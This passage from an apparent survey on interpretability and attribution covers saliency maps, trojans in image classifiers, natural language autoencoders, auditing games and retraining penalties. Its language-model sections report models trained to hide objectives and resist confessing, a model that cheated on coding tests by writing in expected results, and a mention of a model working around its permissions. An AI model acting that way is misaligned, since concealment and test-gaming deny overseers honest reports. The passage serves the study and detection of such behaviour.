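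Someone who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it. On those pictures, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps from the faulty and normal models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. That is mostly weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps do differ. But the difference doesn't identify the tag, and a developer rarely has a fault-free version of the same model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures what explanations reveal about unknown cues in another way, and reports more favorable results for some explanations.

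A study with 200 participants also found that saliency maps had limited practical value. People who saw only the predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad maps the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about spurious cues. The maps may have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it is a tool for confirming a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, in which the best method depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

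A cue can also cause an error by being absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognize sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not highlight a patch that wasn't in the picture, but attribution to the training data exposed it. Grad-CAM may still point to a missing cue if the cue always appeared in the same place during training. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained with a small white square in the top left corner of every automobile picture. On pictures without the square, the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell on that corner 92% of the time, against 56% for a plain saliency map. Someone reading the map would then have to guess why an empty corner mattered, and the book warns that such tools work "only if you know to check".

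Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made the search easier in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by giving the attribution methods pictures that contained the cue. They planted trojans, hidden links between a cue and a wrong answer. For example, a smiley patch made the model answer "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. They compared 16 attribution methods with a simple edge detector on 100 pictures with patches. Only occlusion, which covers one area at a time and measures the change in the output, beat the edge detector consistently. Five others beat it modestly on average. Occlusion is itself a series of small interventions, and it is known to struggle with very small or very large cues.

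Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods for cases where the user has no picture of the trigger. These methods generate or search for images likely to produce the wrong answer. Groups of 100 people used the images to try to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. They caution that their benchmark has only 12 trojans, and that models learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

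Like SpRAy, more recent methods combine many explanations to try to improve discovery. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, criticize the usual practice of judging maps one by one and assuming that people can see the cue. They use correlations between attribution profiles to locate suspicious regions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarizes maps by meaningful image regions and detects shortcuts found in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to find several unknown cues in the same model.

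The clearest recent success is with audio classifiers. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers learned as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms for models without shortcuts. This suggests that software can discover shortcuts by comparing explanations and describing what they have in common, although five planted cues are a small test.

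### Testing a suspicion by steering

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool that scores SAE features in CLIP by their activity times the gradient. To check a feature's score, the user moves a slider that changes its activity from $a$ to $a(1+m)$, where $m=-1$ removes the feature and $m=1$ doubles its activity, and immediately sees the new prediction.

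Participants first studied the attributions alone and then got the slider. In one task, text written over a picture caused the wrong answer. In the other, changing a person from male to female moved the prediction toward a lower-status job.

| | Overlaid text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
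| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

After steering, six of the eight participants based their trust in the explanation on how the model responded, which is a better reason than a plausible map, and the tool made this easy to check. But the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how much attribution helped, because no group used the sliders without attribution scores. One participant corrected the text error in four attempts without identifying the problem or the responsible feature. Another corrected predictions by amplifying features related to the right answer, such as "banana", which can override an error without finding its cause.

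Each correction also applied to only one picture, and three participants pointed out that it might not carry over to others. Both cues were easy to see in the pictures, and one participant wanted to try the tool on a problem they could not have solved on their own.

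## Finding the cause of a language model's behavior

A fault in a language model can be much harder to explain than the picture errors that Labarta and colleagues studied, because the cause may be one phrase in a long prompt, or something in the training data that doesn't show up in the conversation. Several tools now turn a model's internal activity into words or labeled features that an investigator can read. But a person or another language model can also guess the cause from the transcript, so the tools help only if they lead investigators to causes that such a reader would miss.

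Attribution methods have helped auditors find causes that researchers planted in a model, and they helped diagnose at least one real model fault at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a large test on behaviors that nobody had planted, they provided no benefit over reading the transcript alone.

### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one example from the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, a user wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

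Investigators examined this prompt with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity at a chosen word. At the word "next", well before "vodka", the oracle produced the description "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described broken English, "likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also activated at "next". The investigators then ran the oracle on five transcripts, each switching to a different language, and searched its descriptions for language names. In all five, the name of the eventual language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote anything in that language.

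In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Because Russian appeared so early and with so little reason, they suspected malformed fine-tuning examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues and reply in it. They later found training data that matched this description.

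Neither the paper nor the system card's section on language switching reports that anyone corrected the data and retrained the model, and neither gives the rate of language switching before and after such a change. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the examples caused the behavior. That is plausible, but the published evidence shows only that some data matched a hypothesis. It doesn't compare models trained with and without those data, so the case supports a diagnosis but doesn't yet show that correcting the data fixes the behavior.

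No one compared the tools with ordinary data inspection either. A simple program could look for fine-tuning examples whose prompt and answer are in different languages, and the symptom alone would be a good reason to run it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) checked whether a language model could guess the cause without any internal readings. They described the behavior to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for the five most likely causes. Claude Opus 4.1 included the malformed data in its first three guesses all ten times, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so six times. For three other findings from the same paper, the right explanation was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten.

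The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, but in this case someone with access to the training data could have checked the leading guess directly.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The tool in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the model's internal activity $h$ at one word and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activity. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

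$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in $h$. The finished NLAs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activity. (The "activation oracle" in the system card seems to have been an early version of this tool, since it also wrote free-form descriptions and the paper presents the same investigation as NLA work.)

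This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions still contain many false claims about the text, such as quotations of sentences that aren't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighboring words were more likely to be true, so they look for recurring themes. Readers can check a quotation against the transcript, but they can't check a claim about what the model believed that way.

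Even an accurate reading can suggest the wrong cause. In another test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the system card, the first analysis found features related to deception, which suggested that the model might have intended to deceive. The investigators then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. It showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that result more than on the tool's. The deception features became active on the words after the answer, too late to have caused it.

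### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. They first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models, so finding a single behavior, such as adding chocolate where it didn't belong, was not enough.

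*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams won. SAEs were among the available techniques, but the result is weak evidence that reading a model's internals is enough by itself. Anthropic explains that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behavior to the training data.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh for every game. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of its games, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But the agents succeeded with an SAE trained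 on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was in effect a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

They therefore replayed the game with an NLA trained only on generic text. Agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without the NLA, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and found descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models. This is the best evidence that reading a model's internals can reveal a cause that its behavior doesn't reveal.

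But the advantage was narrow, and the agents still lost more than five games in six. The NLA read a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.

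The NLA did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from fine-tuning and looked mostly there. The NLA raised their success rate.

The game has only one planted motive, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the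 results, without reading the target's internals. The three versions of this approach succeeded in 52–58% of runs.

Tools that used model internals improved the agent's success with some models and reduced it with others. For models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Under the stronger kind of training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. In one favorable case, SAE features raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the methods that generate many prompts detected it in 15.

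Sometimes the agent had useful evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

### A test on behaviors nobody planted

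Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find unexpected behaviors in ordinary use and test what drives them. Most of its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags behavior that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them.
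3. An AI investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a classifier measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, explained a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, which didn't change what the code did, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names had therefore caused most of the errors.

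The researchers turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. Each question is whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a particular behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims), so that the correct answer wouldn't depend on sampling noise. They also removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effects they couldn't reproduce, though the overall result was the same without these filters.

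A language model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools. The first tool was an activation oracle, which answered questions about part of the transcript. The other two covered up to 32 positions per call, and gave either NLA descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features at each position. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

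| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Tests on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result. The researchers found no gain from varying the number of calls and positions, rewriting the prompts by hand, or having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better settings.

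### Why the tools didn't help

The predictor did use the tools' output. For `randomNum`, the NLA described a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Nothing in the NLA descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would make no difference.

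Other NLA descriptions misled the predictor. When asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behavior. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. With only the transcript, it had leaned toward the right answer, because the name appeared nowhere else.

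More generally, the tools mostly describe what is present, not what causes what. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior itself, but the transcript already showed both. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for descriptions that explicitly connected the two as cause and effect, and it found them for three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the predictions from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001.

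The readings also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims. A developer who relied on its answers would have dismissed more of the real causes.

Another option is to ask the model about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models learned to do this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well. The improvement was therefore not evidence that a model can use private knowledge of its own workings.

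### What the result leaves open

The test favors the transcript reader in one respect, because it covers only causes that are in the prompt. It doesn't cover causes in the training data, the kind that the language-switching investigation and the auditing game led to. It also excludes methods that intervene on the model, such as steering and activation patching, because using them comes close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor must predict. The test's results therefore don't apply to OpenAI's latent attribution, which estimates each SAE feature's effect on an output, or to work that traces a behavior to preference data.

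Anthropic uses tools like these three for its system cards, and Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons the tools might work better there. The behaviors in system cards tend to be more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool a grader, and may have clearer internal representations than a coding mistake. Investigators can also focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. Many system-card claims are about what the model believed, for example that a way around its permissions was legitimate. Detecting such a belief can be useful even if it didn't cause the behavior.

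But a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. For example, evidence that the model thought its workaround was legitimate is reassuring mainly because it suggests the model would not have used the workaround otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until they are tested experimentally. They add that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much the tools added.

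When the cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt is the obvious alternative and costs little. A full CHIVE investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the target. By comparison, training an NLA for Gemma took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main stage alone. A user also learns from the edit how to avoid the error, in this case by renaming the parameters, but a developer doesn't learn how to make the model read `max` and `min` correctly.

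### From planted behaviors to natural ones

The tools that added nothing in CHIVE had all done well on models with planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret. A good way to find the word is to list the concepts active just before the model starts its answer and pick out any that the prompt doesn't mention. In most natural cases the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out from the other active concepts.

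*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how the way a behavior is planted in a model affects how easily tools can find it. A model with a planted behavior is usually called a "model organism". The researchers trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk therefore had little to do with how strongly the model displayed it.

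One of the seven methods was meant to resemble how a quirk might arise by accident. The researchers altered some of the preference data in the model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models made by this method. The researchers also trained 96 more models on answers from models that had been trained or prompted to show a quirk. Among those that learned from a trained model, the average was 16.3%. These figures come from an easier version of the task, in which the oracle could compare each model's activity with that of the model before the quirk was added. Developers often don't have that earlier model.

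A tool's ranking on one kind of planted model was also a poor predictor of its ranking on another, and success on one convenient kind can greatly overstate how well a tool will do on others. The methods that produced the easiest targets varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, while shuffling the order of the training data made little difference. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways. Their models have only about a billion parameters, and even the realistic quirks were planted, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on natural behaviors.

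The language-switching fault resembles both groups. Nobody planted it, but it apparently came from a consistent error in the fine-tuning data, and the concept "Russian" appeared in the internal readings before anything in the prompt accounted for it. That may be why the readings were informative for this fault but not in CHIVE. If so, a concept with no source in the prompt is a good reason to search the training data. When the readings only repeat what the prompt contains, a developer will probably learn more by editing the prompt.

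## Retraining a model to rely on the right inputs

Suppose a developer knows, perhaps from saliency maps, that an image classifier relies on a watermark. One way to fix this is to mark the irrelevant pixels in the training images and retrain the model with a penalty on any attribution to them. Attribution is then part of the training objective as well as a way to find the fault.

Such penalties can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a cue with a clear position in the picture. But simple changes to the training data sometimes work about as well. In one carefully tested case, random marks worked as well as correct ones.

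### Penalizing the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

$$L = \sum_n -\log p(y_n \mid x_n) + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p(k \mid x_n) \right)^2$$

Here $p(k \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_n$ is the correct class. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input $d$ of that example as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. (The full loss also has a standard penalty on large weights.)

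A toy carton detector has two inputs. $x_1$ is 1 for a box shape and −1 for any other shape, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a watermark and −1 if there isn't. The model turns the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. In the training data, the two inputs always have the same value. With two classes, the gradient for the watermark is $(1-2p)w_2$. The table compares two models on a watermarked carton, with a mask on the watermark and $\lambda = 1$.

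| | Model that relies on the watermark | Model that relies on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | (1, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Probability of "carton" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Task loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | 8.36 | 0 |
| Total loss | 8.38 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "carton" without the watermark | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The task loss can't distinguish the watermark model from the shape model, because they make the same predictions on every training picture. The masked penalty strongly favors the shape model. If the mask covered both inputs, the penalty would wrongly favor the watermark model, at 9.29 versus 14.87 for the shape model.

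Ross and colleagues showed that the position of the mask can matter in trained networks too. They made tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but penalizing them for relying on the corners made them learn the other one. This required marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included marked pictures, 50 were enough.

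A harder test used pictures of handwritten digits with a gray square added to a corner of each. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits, and masking the squares restored it to that level.

They also tried a version that doesn't require anyone to mark inputs. It trains a model, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another. On the digits, one round restored ordinary accuracy, but by the last round the models were using the squares again in some cases. A person still has to decide which model relies on the right inputs.

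The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the validation data usually contain the same cue, so the value with the best validation accuracy may leave the model relying on it. Ross and colleagues recommend making the task loss and the penalty about equal in size, and found that an error of a factor of ten did little harm.

The penalty also misses a watermark whose effect has saturated, because the gradient there is zero. Anders and colleagues object more broadly that a loss term that improves the attribution map doesn't guarantee that the model uses its inputs differently, because other researchers have manipulated models to produce arbitrary maps without changing their predictions.

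### Skin patches and sugar beets

In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a colored patch next to them and none of the cancers do. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used a penalty called CDEP to train a network to ignore the patches. CDEP penalizes a score rather than the gradient. The score separates the marked pixels' contribution to the output from the contribution of everything else.

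On test pictures without patches, CDEP raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched pictures out of the training data raised it to 0.59. The 0.02 difference is small, since the scores are averages over three runs with standard deviations of up to 0.012. A program, rather than saliency maps, located the patches by looking for regions whose color differed from skin.

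The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered F1 to 0.46 in this experiment, but that was probably not a fair trial. The penalty needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they couldn't try many settings. In a later comparison on lesion photographs, a modified version of the penalty worked well.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger improvement. The network had to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that record many wavelengths of light. It reached a suspiciously high 99% accuracy, and saliency maps showed that it recognized the infected samples by the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers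 masked everything except leaf tissue and penalized gradients in the masked area, at the network's last convolutional layer.

Accuracy on the original test images fell to 95% after retraining. To check whether the network still relied on the gel, the researchers replaced the background of every test image with a constant value. When that value was the average of the whole image, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. When it was the average of the background, they scored 81% and 87%, respectively. The corrected network's maps also highlighted the disease spots, which the original network's maps had mostly left out.

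The same repair only partly worked on ordinary color photographs of the leaves. No setting made the network trained on them ignore the background completely, perhaps because three color channels carry too little information about the disease.

Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a network on PASCAL pictures, where a source tag identifies the horse pictures. The attribution maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some loss is expected when the test set contains the cue, because the model can no longer use it. A test with the tags pasted onto other pictures would show whether the loss was worth it.

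### Changing a cue's direction inside the network

A mask is hard to draw if a cue changes its position or shape. Anders and colleagues avoid this by working with the cue's direction inside the network. They take the direction $v$ from a linear probe for the cue, scale it to length 1, and suppress the cue by changing the activity $a$ at one layer to

$$a' = a - v v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average activity on clean pictures, so every picture gets the clean average along $v$.

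Their other repair adds the cue to training pictures of every class, either in the pixels or along $v$. On 100 ImageNet classes, they compared it with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the cue in the pixels clearly helped with the carton watermark and a jigsaw cutting pattern, and helped slightly with mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. It made no visible difference for several smaller cues, which hadn't affected the models much before the repair.

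Adding the direction $v$ instead gave large improvements for all four cues tested. But the researchers also used $v$ to insert the cue into the test data, so the test shows only that the network learned to ignore $v$, which may not fully represent the cue. For one cue, a colored pattern on ocarinas, saliency maps suggested that $v$ missed much of the pattern.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, compared all these repairs on pictures of skin lesions. They inserted a line of text into some training pictures of one class, then put the text on every test picture. They made the masks by using attribution to trace the cue's direction back to the pixels. The table shows F1 scores in percent on these test pictures. They retrained only the last layers for every method except suppression, which needs no retraining.

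| Repair | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 39.2 | 70.4 | 65.8 |
| CDEP | 7.2 | 60.9 | – |
| Suppressing the direction | 7.6 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Adding the direction in training | 12.5 | 52.9 | 72.4 |

The gradient penalty was the most consistent repair, and suppression did not help. For band-aids, which are a real cue in these data, every repair helped, but only by 0.5 to 4.5 points, with suppression adding 1 or 2. On test pictures without added text, the gradient penalty lowered performance by 1 to 3 points.

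Adding the direction in training nearly doubled EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, but the share of attribution that fell on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Someone who judged the repair by its saliency maps would have concluded that it had failed.

### When random guidance works as well

Visual question answering models, which answer questions about pictures, often rely on the question alone. If most answers to "What color is the…?" are "white" in training, a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this because the common answers in its test set differ from those in its training set.

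HINT and SCR, two methods from 2019, were designed to make visual question answering models rely on the image. They train the model so that its gradients are largest at the image regions that people consider relevant. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, and the obvious explanation was that the models had learned to rely on the right regions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested that explanation in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by changing the guidance. They inverted the human scores, which taught the model to look at irrelevant regions, and also tried random scores. Without any guidance, the model's test accuracy was 40.1%.

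| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people marked as relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, new in each pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of guidance were not statistically significant. On at least 89% of the test questions, a model with human guidance and one with irrelevant or random guidance were either both right or both wrong.

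Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra loss acts as general regularization, which keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. With human guidance, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to about 75%. A model that fits the common training answers less closely does better when the test answers are different. If this is right, the methods should lower accuracy when the common answers are the same in training and test. On such a dataset, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

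They then wrote a regularizer that uses no information about the picture. It pushes the model's score for every answer, including the correct one, toward zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%.

With human guidance, a larger share of the models' correct answers depended mainly on a relevant region than with the other kinds of guidance, though the share was still only 30% with HINT and 20% with SCR. This improvement in attribution did not increase accuracy.

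Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests underrate these methods. The models receive imperfect descriptions of image regions that often omit the relevant object, so relying on the right region can't help. When they corrected the evaluation for this, they found that the methods can be much more effective. This makes the negative result less general, but it doesn't restore the original explanation for the gain of 8 to 10 points, because the models made that gain on the uncorrected data.

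### Better accuracy with worse maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether repairs that improve accuracy also move attribution to the right place. The repairs did so in an artificial task with a marker in the corner, but not on real X-rays.

The X-ray task was to detect pneumonia. In training, 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from one direction, and in the test, most had X-rays taken from the other. Doctors had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The researchers compared ordinary training with the penalty of Ross and colleagues and a similar penalty called GradMask. They also tried training on pictures with the pixels outside the boxes shuffled, and ActDiff, which penalizes differences between the network's internal activity on the original and shuffled pictures.

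The accuracy columns show the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The overlap column shows how well the most highlighted pixels matched the boxes, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Accuracy, direction reversed | Overlap, direction reversed | Accuracy, direction uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
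| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

ActDiff had the best accuracy under the reversal but the worst overlap. GradMask improved the maps slightly, but accuracy stayed near chance. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals, shuffling raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77, although the average map showed more reliance on the shoulder than before.

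Viviano and colleagues suggest that one reason for the mismatch is that a network can learn a pattern inside the marked area and also respond to it outside. The direction of an X-ray also affects the whole image, including the lungs, so no mask can remove its effect. They caution that their datasets were small and that the training and test data differed greatly. Even so, the results are a good reason not to use a better-looking map as evidence that a repair worked.

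### When general regularization can be ruled out

The regularization account could apply to other penalties too. Ross and colleagues note that penalizing the gradient on every input, an established form of regularization, can improve generalization without any information about which inputs are relevant. *Elastic Representation* (2025) describes another general penalty, which improves accuracy on the groups of pictures where a spurious cue misleads the model, with little loss of average accuracy.

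The most direct check is to apply the same penalty with masks in the wrong places, as Shrestha and colleagues did. Another useful control is a penalty on every input, tuned just as carefully. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a model that has learned to rely on the right inputs shouldn't need to do much worse on its training data. A final check is to change only the cue in the test pictures and measure how much the output changes.

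The sugar beet experiment includes that last test but no wrong masks. Like the question-answering methods, ActDiff helped when the X-ray direction misled the model and hurt when it didn't. ActDiff wasn't tested with random masks, so this pattern can't show whether the boxes mattered.

Pahde and colleagues corrected one network for skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers, which provides something close to a wrong-mask control. A general regularizer should help with all three cues at once. But the band-aid step raised F1 on pictures with pasted band-aids from 61.0 to 63.6 and barely changed it on pictures with pasted rulers (60.7 to 61.1). The ruler step then raised the ruler score to 64.0 and left the band-aid score about the same. These are small differences in one network, but they suggest that the positions of the masks mattered. Together with the corner-pixel experiment, they make it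 unlikely that general regularization explains every success of these penalties.

### Corrective images and balanced groups

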